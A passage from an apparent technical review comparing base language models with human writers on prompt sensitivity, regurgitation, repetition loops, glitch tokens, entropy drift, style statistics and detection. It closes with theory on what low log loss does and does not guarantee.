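Two other studies measured order effects. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of models based on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the survey literature describes order effects in people as generally modest. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether questions about nearby or distant affordable housing came first. The estimated effect of distance shifted by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models and by 0.04 in people. But the confidence interval for people extends at least 0.17 in both directions, so their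 true shift could be as large as that of two of the models.

People and models differ in degree in how wording and order affect them, but the effect of token boundaries on models has no human counterpart. A space at the end of a prompt can ruin a base model's prediction of the next word, but it doesn't change how a person reads the sentence.

### Copying from other texts

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide a human baseline for recitation in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave chat models ordinary writing tasks and collected short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had written for the same purposes, all newer than the models' training data. They searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, roughly eight or nine words.

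The median human text contained no match in any of the three categories. For models, the median share of matching text was as high as 7.5%. Only OpenAI's GPT models had a median of zero, and only on stories. Across a wider set of tasks, matches covered an average of 7% to 15% of a model's output.

The most extreme copying came from people. The median human film review had no text matching the web, but the average was over 7% because a few reviewers had copied almost everything. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 reviews that matched the web for at least 80% of their length. Of these, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site and 21 repeated reviews from elsewhere.

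A 50-character match doesn't always come from memory. One of the models' matches was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Forum users also make typos and use slang, which break up matches, so models may score higher partly because their prose is more polished. But when the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training cutoff as for later ones, which is evidence of memorization. Aerni and colleagues tested no base models. Since post-training strongly suppressed recitation in Llama 3.1 405B, the gap with people might well be wider for base models.

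People who recite from memory are a closer comparison than plagiarists, who usually have the source in front of them. Many Muslims learn the entire Quran by heart, about 77,000 words, so length alone does not separate people from models. But they need years of deliberate practice, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model began to recite Wikipedia passages once 16 copies were scattered through its training corpus. GPT-J also memorized 1% of the Pile, which is more text than any person could memorize.

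People sometimes copy without noticing, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously taken the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine". Cryptomnesia resembles a model's recitation more than deliberate plagiarism does, because the person isn't consulting a source. But it typically involves a tune, an idea or a phrase, and a 2,680-word run like the one from Llama's base version would be hard to explain that way.

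### Repetition in patients and by choice

Some neurological patients involuntarily repeat their own syllables, words or phrases, often at an increasing pace. *Best Practices in the Clinical Management of Progressive Supranuclear Palsy* calls this symptom palilalia. Perseveration is a broader term for continuing any response after it is no longer appropriate. *We Move or Are We Moved?* gives the example of a patient who is asked to draw one loop and keeps drawing loops. Psychiatrists use the term verbigeration for the monotonous repetition of words or phrases without apparent meaning, mainly in catatonia.

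Compulsive repetition in people can closely resemble a model's repetition loop. According to *A review of brain circuitries involved in stuttering*, the patient for whom neurologists coined the word "palilalia" gave sensible answers to questions and then repeated those answers compulsively. A model in a loop also tends to repeat a sentence that was reasonable the first time. In Tourette syndrome, another person's words can trigger the repetition. *Clinical Features That Evoke the Concept of Disinhibition in Tourette Syndrome* mentions patients who answer one "hello" with several. Other cases fit less well. *Involuntary Vocalisations and a Complex Hyperkinetic Movement Disorder* (Dietl, Auer and colleagues, 2003) describes a 73-year-old woman who, after a brain haemorrhage, rapidly repeated words and meaningless syllables unrelated to what she was saying.

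The repetition in palilalia follows a different course from a model's loop. Palilalia usually stops after four to eight repeats, which often get faster and quieter, and it seldom occurs when patients read aloud or recite a text they know well. A model's loop can repeat a sentence hundreds of times without any such change. Patients may also be aware of the repetition and distressed by it. *Gait-induced palilalia in a patient with hemiplegia due to cerebral infarction* (Kaneko, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who repeated the meaningless word "wai", mostly while walking. He saw psychiatrists because the stress of it made him irritable, and after five months of medication the repetition had almost disappeared. None of this suggests a shared mechanism, and a speech symptom would rarely appear in the written documents that models are trained on.

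Healthy people repeat themselves on purpose, in refrains, litanies and the counting threads that some of GPT-2's glitch tokens came from. A songwriter plans where a refrain will return and when the song will end, and each post in a counting thread gives the next number.

The rate of repetition in ordinary text doesn't separate people from base models very well. Under plain sampling, GPT-2 Large looped about as rarely as human text does. In a related study, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had readers mark errors in news paragraphs without knowing who had written them. When GPT-3, a base model, always chose the most likely token, readers marked more errors in its text than in text sampled from the much smaller GPT-2 XL. When the same method included a penalty on words already used, readers marked about as few errors as in human writing.

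People and models differ more clearly in what they expect after a repeat. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, two to four times in a row, and stopped now and then to ask for the next word. A version of GPT-2 Small adapted to whole words took the same test. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.87 the first time through, 0.24 the second time and 0.05 the third. People got somewhat better with each repetition, while the model was nearly perfect after a single showing. Perfect recall of the previous copy, which people don't have, is what allows a model to get stuck in a loop. When the researchers made the attention heads in one middle layer favor recent words, as human memory does, the model's accuracy moved toward the human level.

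People who make up a random sequence of numbers also tend to avoid repeats, even though chance produces them. In ten whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 10, about three on average repeat an earlier one. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that the base version of Llama 3.1 most often produced three repeats, as true chance does, and that its post-trained versions most often produced none. The base model is less like people on this test because its output is closer to random. Its behavior may still match the corpus, since web pages contain plenty of computer-generated numbers.

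### Unknown words and joined documents

The closest everyday equivalent of a glitch token is a word the reader has never seen. Someone who doesn't know what " SolidGoldMagikarp" means can still copy it letter by letter. Medieval scribes who knew no Greek could even copy Greek words as shapes. They often made mistakes, but the mistakes look like Greek letters, not an unrelated word such as "distribute".

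People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, come closer to the models' behavior in that they may read a word aloud as a related one, such as "monkey" for "ape". GPT-5 similarly replaced the Abkhaz word for "population" with a word for "people". But these patients have great difficulty with made-up words, which GPT-J copied easily. The failures differ in kind because a person sees the letters of an unknown word, while a model receives a glitch token as a single unit.

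The closest human counterparts to document switching are texts that no single author writes from start to finish, such as anthologies, scrapbooks and web pages where an article runs into an advertisement. Individual writers also wander off the subject. In some psychoses, speech slides from one topic to another, but the speaker doesn't start reciting a software manual or speaking as a different person.

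Dou and colleagues measured wandering, though not switching itself. One of the error types their readers marked was text that is unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicts it. In their example, GPT-3 continues a story about an Apple car and then suddenly writes, "We know what you're thinking: Another Monday?" Readers marked less text of this type in human articles than in GPT-3's paragraphs, and GPT-3 showed no improvement over GPT-2 XL. These judgments are uncertain, since a single reader marked only about 31% of the off-topic text that the other nine readers of the same paragraph had found between them.

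### Contests in next-word prediction

Base models are trained to predict text, and they do it better than people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web pages and guess each token before seeing it. The participants were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap comes from tokens that aren't whole words, which are odd units for people to guess. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

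A single guess reveals nothing about the rest of a person's expectations, so a second game estimated people's log loss. Nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, but a player can say how much likelier one token is than another. If $h(x)$ is the player's probability for token $x$ and $y$ is the token that really came next, then

$$h(y)=\left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

If a player's expectations after "So long and thanks for" match the earlier four-word distribution, the ratios of the words' probabilities to that of *all* are 1, 0.75, 0.34 and 0.18. They add up to 2.27, and the inverse is 0.44, the correct probability of *all*. To avoid asking about every token, Shlegeris and colleagues drew candidates from GPT-2 Small and weighted the answers to correct for this sampling. By this estimate, people predicted worse than GPT-2 Small. However, the method heavily penalizes poorly judged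 odds, and players could choose only among eleven values between 1% and 99%, so the guessing contest is stronger evidence.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that knowledge explains part of the models' lead. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace. A reader who has never heard of Tupelo can't predict the city's name. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Models also have nearly perfect access to everything earlier in the document.

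People read predictable words faster, and for years, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Since about 2022 this relationship has reversed, and the strongest predictors match reading times less well. Oh and Linzen note that larger models assign proper names higher probabilities than human reading times suggest, and that sentences such as "The old man the boat", which confuse people badly, are only mildly difficult for models.

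When people supply the next word instead of reading it, larger models match their choices better than smaller ones do, but still not closely. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared the Pythia base models' predictions with people's answers to 3,085 sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people. The best model assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that three quarters of the people chose. Jacobs and Grobol counted just the first token of each answer, which if anything overstates the model's probability for the word, because other words can begin with the same token.

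Part of this mismatch comes from the task. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", volunteers wrote nouns such as "hive" and "swarm", while one of the small models also predicted "new", which could start a longer phrase. But when Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only words that people had given, it still gave most of those words too little probability. This shows that the model differs from laboratory volunteers, but not necessarily from people who write documents.

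A hundred volunteers also give only a coarse estimate of what people expect. A word that one person in 1,000 would choose turns up in only about 10% of groups of that size. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that this low resolution is one reason model probabilities predict reading effort better than human completions do.

None of these contests measures writing. An author has something to say and needs one good way to say it, not a guess at the next word. A predictor has to assign probability to everything that any author might say next. If half of all reviewers would praise a hotel and half would complain, the best prediction is an even split between praise and complaint. Text sampled from that prediction reads like one reviewer's work only if every later sentence keeps to the opinion sampled first.

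Small lapses of this kind hardly affect a prediction score. If a model gives 1% of its probability at each step to tokens that no person would write there, its log loss rises by about 0.01 nats per token. The two smallest GPT-Neo models in Shlegeris and colleagues' study differ by about 0.49 nats on the Pile, and both predict better than people. So a model could have this flaw and still outscore people on these tests, even though 87% of its 200-token samples would contain at least one token that no person would have written.

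### The five behaviors side by side

| Behavior | Nearest human case | Measured difference | Kind or degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document switching | Compilations and badly joined web pages | Readers marked more off-topic text in GPT-3's paragraphs than in human articles | Degree compared with web pages, kind compared with a single author |
| Glitch tokens | Copying an unknown word | GPT-J copied 20% of glitch tokens and 100% of nonsense strings; no matching test of people | Kind |
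| Repetition loops | Palilalia, refrains and counting threads | Palilalia usually stops after four to eight repeats; greedy loops run to the token limit | Degree for loops that end, kind for loops that lock |
| Regurgitation | Plagiarism, memorized scripture and unconscious borrowing | Median overlap with the web of 0% for people and up to 7.5% for chat models | Degree |
| Prompt sensitivity | Wording and order effects in surveys | Standard deviation across prompt changes of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for instruction-tuned models | Degree for wording and order, kind for token boundaries |

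## Statistical comparison of generated and human text

A model could have all the individual faults described so far while most of its output stays close to human writing. To judge the output as a whole, researchers compare the statistics of thousands of generated and human texts.

### Entropy that rises during a text

A model that matched human text exactly would be entropy calibrated at every position in a text. Let $H_t$ be the model's entropy at the $t$-th token of its own samples, and $L_t$ its log loss at the $t$-th token of human texts. The calibration error for texts of $T$ tokens is

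$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(H_t-L_t)$$

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured the entropy of text generated by four models and found it too high in all of them. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the corresponding figure for its own long samples was 61.2. When generating, it was in effect choosing among about 61 plausible continuations at each step instead of 24, a difference of 0.95 nats. Entropy started near the log loss on human text and rose as the generated text got longer.

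Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories from a Reddit forum and solutions to programming problems. For each kind of text, the models received 128 tokens from each of 5,000 human examples and generated up to 1,024 tokens by plain sampling.

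Log loss stayed flat or fell slightly from the beginning to the end of the human texts, while entropy kept rising in the models' own texts. Larger models predicted human text better, but on prose their entropy rose about as fast as that of smaller models. Fitting the error as proportional to $N^k$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, gave an exponent $k$ of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, $k$ was about −0.13 for prose.

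An exponent of −0.1 means that reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data, with model size growing in proportion. At −0.3, it would take about 2,000 times as much. Smaller reductions are feasible. Qwen2.5's largest model has 144 times as many parameters as its smallest, which is enough to cut the error roughly in half at an exponent of −0.13.

No decoder altered these samples, so the rise comes from the learned distribution. It is less clear how much the rise departs from the training corpus, because the human texts were clean articles, whereas web corpora also contain badly joined pages. Such pages could explain why one of Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations contains a passage about lemon drinks and maple syrup recipes, and another contains fragments of broken web code. Researchers could check this with Pythia, whose corpus is public, by measuring whether its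 log loss also rises along corpus pages that begin like encyclopedia articles.

### How rare tokens could derail a text

Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a deliberately simple model. Word frequencies in human text roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law in which the $i$-th most common word has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1.

The simple model stores $m$ tokens drawn from such a distribution and writes by drawing from its store at random. If it draws a token that it saw only once in training, the text derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with higher entropy. If the chance of drawing such a token is $q$ per step and derailing adds $C$ nats, the average entropy at step $t$ is approximately

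$$H_t \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

With $q=0.1\%$ and $C=3$ nats, entropy is up by about 0.3 nats after 100 tokens.

The chance $q$ equals the share of the training data made up of tokens that occur exactly once. For large $m$, this share is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For $\alpha=1.1$ the exponent is −0.09, so ten times as much data lowers $q$ by only 19%. For $\alpha=1.5$ it is −0.33, and the same increase lowers $q$ by 54%. If $q$ starts at 0.1%, a text of 1,024 tokens has a 64% chance of derailing. Ten times the data reduces this to 56% for $\alpha=1.1$ and 38% for $\alpha=1.5$. $q$ falls slowly when $\alpha$ is near 1 because a larger sample keeps adding new words that appear in it only once.

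The measured exponents roughly follow this prediction:

| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

This is weak support for the explanation. The agreement is across only three datasets and is little more than one contrast between prose and code, which differ in many other ways. The formula also assumes an infinite vocabulary, which requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, so it doesn't properly apply to the Wikipedia data. Cao and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the 5,000 most common tokens, while the explanation is about the rarest ones. Real models also don't draw words independently, so the argument holds only if ideas and topics are as unevenly distributed as words.

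The difference between older and newer families needs another explanation, since all were tested on the same texts. Cao and colleagues suspect that midtraining on cleaner, less varied data caused it, but only Pythia's training details are public. A more direct test of the rare-token account would be to look up each generated token's count in Pythia's corpus and check whether entropy jumps after rare ones.

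### Incoherence and repetition from the same model

The decoder mostly explains why entropy rises in some generated texts but is close to zero in repetition loops. Plain sampling lets in implausible tokens that derail a text, while greedy decoding keeps them out and tends to loop. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* illustrates both outcomes with continuations of "The cat", where entropy falls far below its normal range when the text is repetitive and climbs far above it when the text is nonsensical.

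Plain sampling can also produce both repetitive text and gibberish. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations by entropy. Those below 1 nat per token were repetitive or copied from training text, such as a long numbered list of tropical storms and an article about an episode of *The Office*. Excerpts at about 2.5 nats read like normal articles, and those at 5 nats or more were gibberish. An automatic score of similarity to human text was lower at both extremes.

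Average entropy can rise even when some texts loop. If 5% of texts loop with almost no entropy, 10% derail and reach 5 nats, and the rest stay at 2.5 nats, the average is about 2.63 nats.

Lowering the temperature brings entropy down, and the setting that removed the calibration error was similar for models of all sizes. But it also raises log loss, because people do sometimes use unlikely words. Braverman and colleagues proved that a different correction avoids this cost. It raises the probability of each complete text to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1, but this requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues derived a version that works token by token:

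$$P_{\text{new}}(v\mid c)\propto P(v\mid c)^{1+\alpha_t}\,e^{-\alpha_t F(c,v)}$$

Here $F(c,v)$ is the predicted entropy of the rest of the text if token $v$ follows context $c$, and $\alpha_t$ is a fitted weight for each position (unrelated to the power-law exponent). A positive weight lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to derailed text. If another network can predict $F$ accurately, the correction removes the calibration error without raising log loss. The correction is impractical, however, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every vocabulary entry.

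*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* makes the idea usable with a decoder that looks only a limited number of tokens ahead and checks only the most promising candidates. In tests of creative writing and summarization, a judge model picked this decoder's output more often than that of standard decoders.

Lowering the temperature raises log loss and so moves the model's distribution further from human text in KL divergence. Other corrections reduce the excess entropy without raising log loss, so a model does not need that entropy to cover everything people write.

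Post-trained models can err in the opposite direction. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the entropy of text from models on two online services and found fewer bits per word than in a large corpus of American English. Temperature made little difference. Those services mainly offer chat models, so the result fits the finding that post-training lowers entropy and doesn't conflict with the drift in base models.

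### The probability of rare sentences

Two distributions can have the same entropy, or average surprise, and still assign different probabilities to individual sentences. These differences are hard to measure in English because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore built a language with known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2-type network on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and used its output, sampled at temperature 0.85, as the language. They then trained new networks on a million of its sentences and compared the probabilities these networks assigned to 500,000 other sentences with the true ones.

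The new networks gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The second result is more interesting, because any imperfect network would show a shortfall on average. The average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence from the language to the network, which is positive unless the two match exactly.

The network assigns too little probability to unusual but well-formed sentences, and the missing probability goes to nonsense rather than to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made 15 million damaged sentences by applying up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, such as swapping two tokens or inserting a random one. The network gave the heavily damaged sentences too much probability. Each nonsensical sentence is still extremely unlikely, but there are so many that plain sampling regularly produces some. This fits the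 drift toward incoherence.

When the network trained on 30 million different sentences, its error fell at first and then leveled off. When it trained repeatedly on the same million, its probabilities for those sentences became almost exactly right after about five passes, but it still gave unseen sentences too little probability. A model's accuracy on memorized text therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on equally good text it has not seen.

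The test was easy in one respect, because the networks had to learn a language produced by a network of their own kind. The errors were larger for artificial languages with lower entropy, and LeBrun and colleagues think that real language is probably more structured than these artificial ones. Their largest network was the size of GPT-2 Large, and 30 million sentences is a tiny corpus by current standards, so we can't assume that current models make errors of the same size.

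Random number choice also has a known target, equal frequencies, though people don't match it. West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base versions of Llama 3.1 chose much more evenly than the post-trained ones, but their most common answer was still 7, as it often is for people. The 70-billion-parameter base model chose less evenly than the 8-billion one, which may mean it is worse at randomness or better at imitating people.

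### Grammar, vocabulary and style

Zipf's law is a weak test of whether a human wrote a text. It depends only on how often each word occurs, so shuffling a text's words doesn't change whether it satisfies the law. Counts of grammatical features are a stronger test.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts, including academic papers, fiction and podcast transcripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, had it write the next 500, and compared the result with the human continuation. They counted 66 features, such as passives, hedges and nouns formed from verbs or adjectives.

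The base versions of Llama 3 used most linguistic features at close to human rates. They differed from people in some ways, such as joining clauses more often and using fewer words like "barely" and "nearly". The instruction-tuned models used participial clauses, as in "dances around the ring, evading" blows, two to five times as often as people did. Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters hardly changed these rates.

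Word counts showed the same contrast but were also affected by the base models' repetition loops. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, which reflects a habit of style, since the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The base version of Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, but largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, combined such features into six dimensions of style, for example how narrative a text is. Because style also varies within a human text, they compared each model's shift from human style with the difference between the two halves of a human text. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style among the models tested, with a shift about as large, on average, as the difference between halves. The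 instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts.

This success did not extend to Czech. Llama and OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 produced no usable Czech texts, and most base models repeated fragments or switched to English. The best model in Czech, the post-trained Claude 3 Opus, deviated from human text about as much as the worst models did in English. A likely cause is that most models are trained on far less Czech than English. A match with human style in English is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the learned distribution.

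*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared human and generated replies in conversations, and found that base models' wording was also closer to the preceding turn than humans' wording was. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap with human replies in wording was 0.061 on the study's similarity score for the base version and 0.046 for the instruction-tuned one. The gap in meaning was smaller for the base version (0.029) than for the instruction-tuned one (0.053). This copying is a form of repetition, though far milder than a repetition loop.

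Human writing also varies more from text to text than model output does. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, had models rewrite Wikipedia articles, news stories and forum answers from their openings or titles. The Llama output varied less than the human originals in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five measures of readability and sentence structure for each type of text. These were mainly instruction-tuned models, and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that none of seven others reproduced the human distribution of features, even with three human examples in the prompt.

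Some evidence suggests that base models have this weakness too. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which human news text was more varied than text from base models. It also describes *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed the grammar of articles in the style of the *New York Times*. Human writers differed more from each other than from any of the six models, as if the models wrote like an average journalist, who could plausibly have written any single article but not a whole newspaper.

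### How well detectors recognize base-model text

A detector combines many small differences between generated and human text into one classification. If it classifies text more accurately than chance, the two distributions must differ.

Reinhart and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on their grammatical features. Guessing would be right half the time. The simpler detector, which adds up a score for each feature, was right about 75% of the time for Llama's base models and well over 90% of the time for the other models. The second, a random forest, can also use combinations of features. It was typically right 93–98% of the time and was less accurate for base models than for instruction-tuned ones.

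The gap between the two detectors suggests that base models use each feature at close to the human rate but combine features in unusual ways. For example, few people write texts with many contractions and many abstract nouns, though either alone is not unusual. Some of the accuracy may come from looping texts, such as a page that repeats "Deborah" 308 times, which any detector can spot. Removing these texts and retraining the detectors would show how much of the difference is stylistic.

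In another test, detectors trained on text from Llama's base models did no better than chance at identifying scientific abstracts generated by GPT-3.5, a chat model. A detector trained on one model and several genres can therefore fail on another model and genre, but this test is not evidence that base-model text is undetectable.

Detection studies don't always use "base" in the same sense. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), it refers to chat models such as GPT-4o before further training on human tweets. That training made their tweets more like human ones in almost every feature measured, which suggests that training on human text can undo much of a chat model's recognizable style.

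### What averages miss

Opposite errors can cancel out in an average. If 10% of a model's texts loop with almost no entropy, 10% derail with an entropy of 5 nats, and the rest have the human value of 2.5, the average is about 2.5. The model then counts as perfectly calibrated, although a fifth of its texts are unusable. Average style scores have the same weakness, because a model that makes half its texts too formal and half too casual can show no shift.

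The style benchmark also doesn't capture the effect of decoding on repetition. Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference in style between temperatures 0 and 1, yet in Czech some models at temperature 0 repeated one sentence or paragraph endlessly. The comparison at that temperature had to exclude those models, so its averages don't include their worst failures.

Faults that depend on rare inputs barely affect any of these statistics. Cao and colleagues' prompts were openings of ordinary documents, so they were very unlikely to contain " SolidGoldMagikarp", and they were cut after a whole token, so none could end in the middle of one. Even including such inputs in proportion to their frequency would barely change the results. If one context in a million raises the log loss on the next token from 2 to 20 nats, the average rises by 0.000018 nats.

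Increasing the sample size is a slow way to find rare faults. For each kind of text, 5,000 samples of 1,024 tokens contain about 5 million tokens. A fault that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 5% chance of appearing in them at least once. A vocabulary scan can find a glitch token that rare because it tests suspicious entries directly, whether or not they appear in the samples.

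## Theory: what low prediction error does and does not guarantee

Pretraining lowers log loss, which is an average, so rare faults barely affect it. A model can therefore be close to the best possible predictor and still regularly write things that no person would.

### What log loss consists of

As in the example of the biased coin, log loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. If $P$ is the distribution of texts in the corpus and $Q$ is the model's, this becomes

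$$-\sum_x P(x)\ln Q(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}}+\underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from text to model}}$$

Training can lower only the divergence. But *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can't in general estimate the divergence, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data. GPT-2 Large's loss on web pages is about 2.52 nats per token, and researchers can't tell from this figure how much of the loss is divergence. If a better model reached 2.0 nats on the same pages, GPT-2 Large's divergence would be at least 0.52 nats, but the better model's divergence would still be unknown.

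The divergence penalizes missing text more than invented text. Suppose that 1% of human texts are recipes and a model gives recipes a total probability of one in a million. This adds 0.082 nats per text to the divergence, and the amount grows without limit as the model's probability for recipes approaches zero. If the model instead assigns 1% of its probability to texts that nobody writes, this adds only 0.010 nats.

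*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows the same asymmetry by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several clusters. Minimizing the KL divergence from data to model gave a wide distribution that also covered regions with no data. Minimizing either of two other distance measures gave a narrow one that fit one cluster well and missed the rest.

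### The cost of a little nonsense

The earlier example of a model that gives 1% of its probability to implausible tokens generalizes to a model $Q$ mixed at each step with any small share $\varepsilon$ of a nonsense distribution $N$:

$$Q_\varepsilon(v\mid c)=(1-\varepsilon)\,Q(v\mid c)+\varepsilon\,N(v\mid c)$$

The mixture gives every token at least $1-\varepsilon$ times its original probability, so the loss rises by at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ nats per token. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is about 0.001 nats, or 0.04% of GPT-2 Large's loss. But the chance of at least one nonsense step in a 1,000-token text is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. For 99% of such texts to contain no nonsense steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00001.

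Theis and colleagues describe a more extreme mixture, in which an image model produces pure noise 99% of the time. This raises the loss by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, per image, while the losses of different models on small photographs can differ by thousands of nats. For a 1,000-token text, the same mixture would raise the loss by less than 0.005 nats per token.

A prompt almost eliminates this kind of flaw. If an ordinary token has a surprisal of 2.5 nats under the good model and 10.8 nats under random choice from 50,000 tokens, one such token in the prompt raises the good model's share from 1% to 98%. A second raises it above 99.99%. Nonsense mixed in at every step is more persistent, because each new token has another chance of being nonsense.

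Low loss does limit the amount of nonsense if it is low for the text as a whole. If people never write any text in a set $A$, then

$$Q(A)\leq 1-e^{-D(P\|Q)}$$

If the divergence is 0.01 nats per text, at most 1% of the model's texts can belong to $A$. If it is 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token text has a divergence of 10 nats, and the limit rises to 99.995%.

### What log loss guarantees better

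Log-loss training gives a stronger guarantee against missing text. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile, the share of texts from the data distribution that the model makes at least $N$ times too improbable:

$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\geq N\right]\leq\frac{D(P\|Q)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

If the divergence is 1 nat per text, the model can give at most 17% of texts a probability 1,000 times too low. This bound becomes useless for long texts, since the divergence generally grows with length. But Chen and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, next-token training achieves good coverage regardless of length, meaning that the model gives few texts a probability that is far too low. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence of trained models grew in proportion to length while coverage stayed the same.

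A developer who draws many answers from a model and keeps the best one needs good coverage, but good coverage doesn't guarantee the quality of the other answers. A model that writes human text half the time and nonsense the other half gives every human text at least half its true probability, so its coverage is perfect for every $N$ above 2. A program that checks the answers can discard the nonsense, but without one, about half the samples a reader sees are nonsense.

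### How a model reaches contexts outside its training

With glitch tokens, the user supplies a context that never occurs in the corpus, so training does not directly constrain the continuation. A model can also create such a context itself, because the context during generation increasingly consists of the model's own output instead of text from real documents, which supply every context in training.

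Suppose a model is writing a biography and happens to sample a fragment of web code. Few documents contain half a biography followed by that fragment, and those that do are probably badly extracted web pages, where more code often follows. More code may therefore be a good prediction, even though the fragment was an error. People make mistakes too, but they usually correct the worst ones before publishing, so the training corpus contains few examples of a text recovering from an absurd token.

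Known bounds on the resulting drift are weak. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* restates a result by Braverman and colleagues that limits the gap between a model's entropy and its log loss. For a text of $T$ tokens, a vocabulary of $M$ tokens and a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ nats per token, the gap for the whole text is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\big(T\ln M+\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

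With $\varepsilon=0.001$, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 15,300 nats. A text of 1,000 uniformly random tokens has an entropy of 10,800 nats, so the bound excludes nothing. It doesn't show that a model this accurate would derail, and the evidence that entropy rises in practice comes from measurements.

### Accumulating errors in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions from recordings, have studied this problem for longer. In text generation, the expert is the human author, the situation is the text so far, and the decision is the next token.

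*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. The number can grow with the square of $T$ because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations, where further mistakes are more likely.

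With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, an imitator that always recovers immediately makes one mistake on average. If its first mistake causes a mistake at every later step, the average is about 368. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites examples in which the number of mistakes grows quadratically with the number of steps, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

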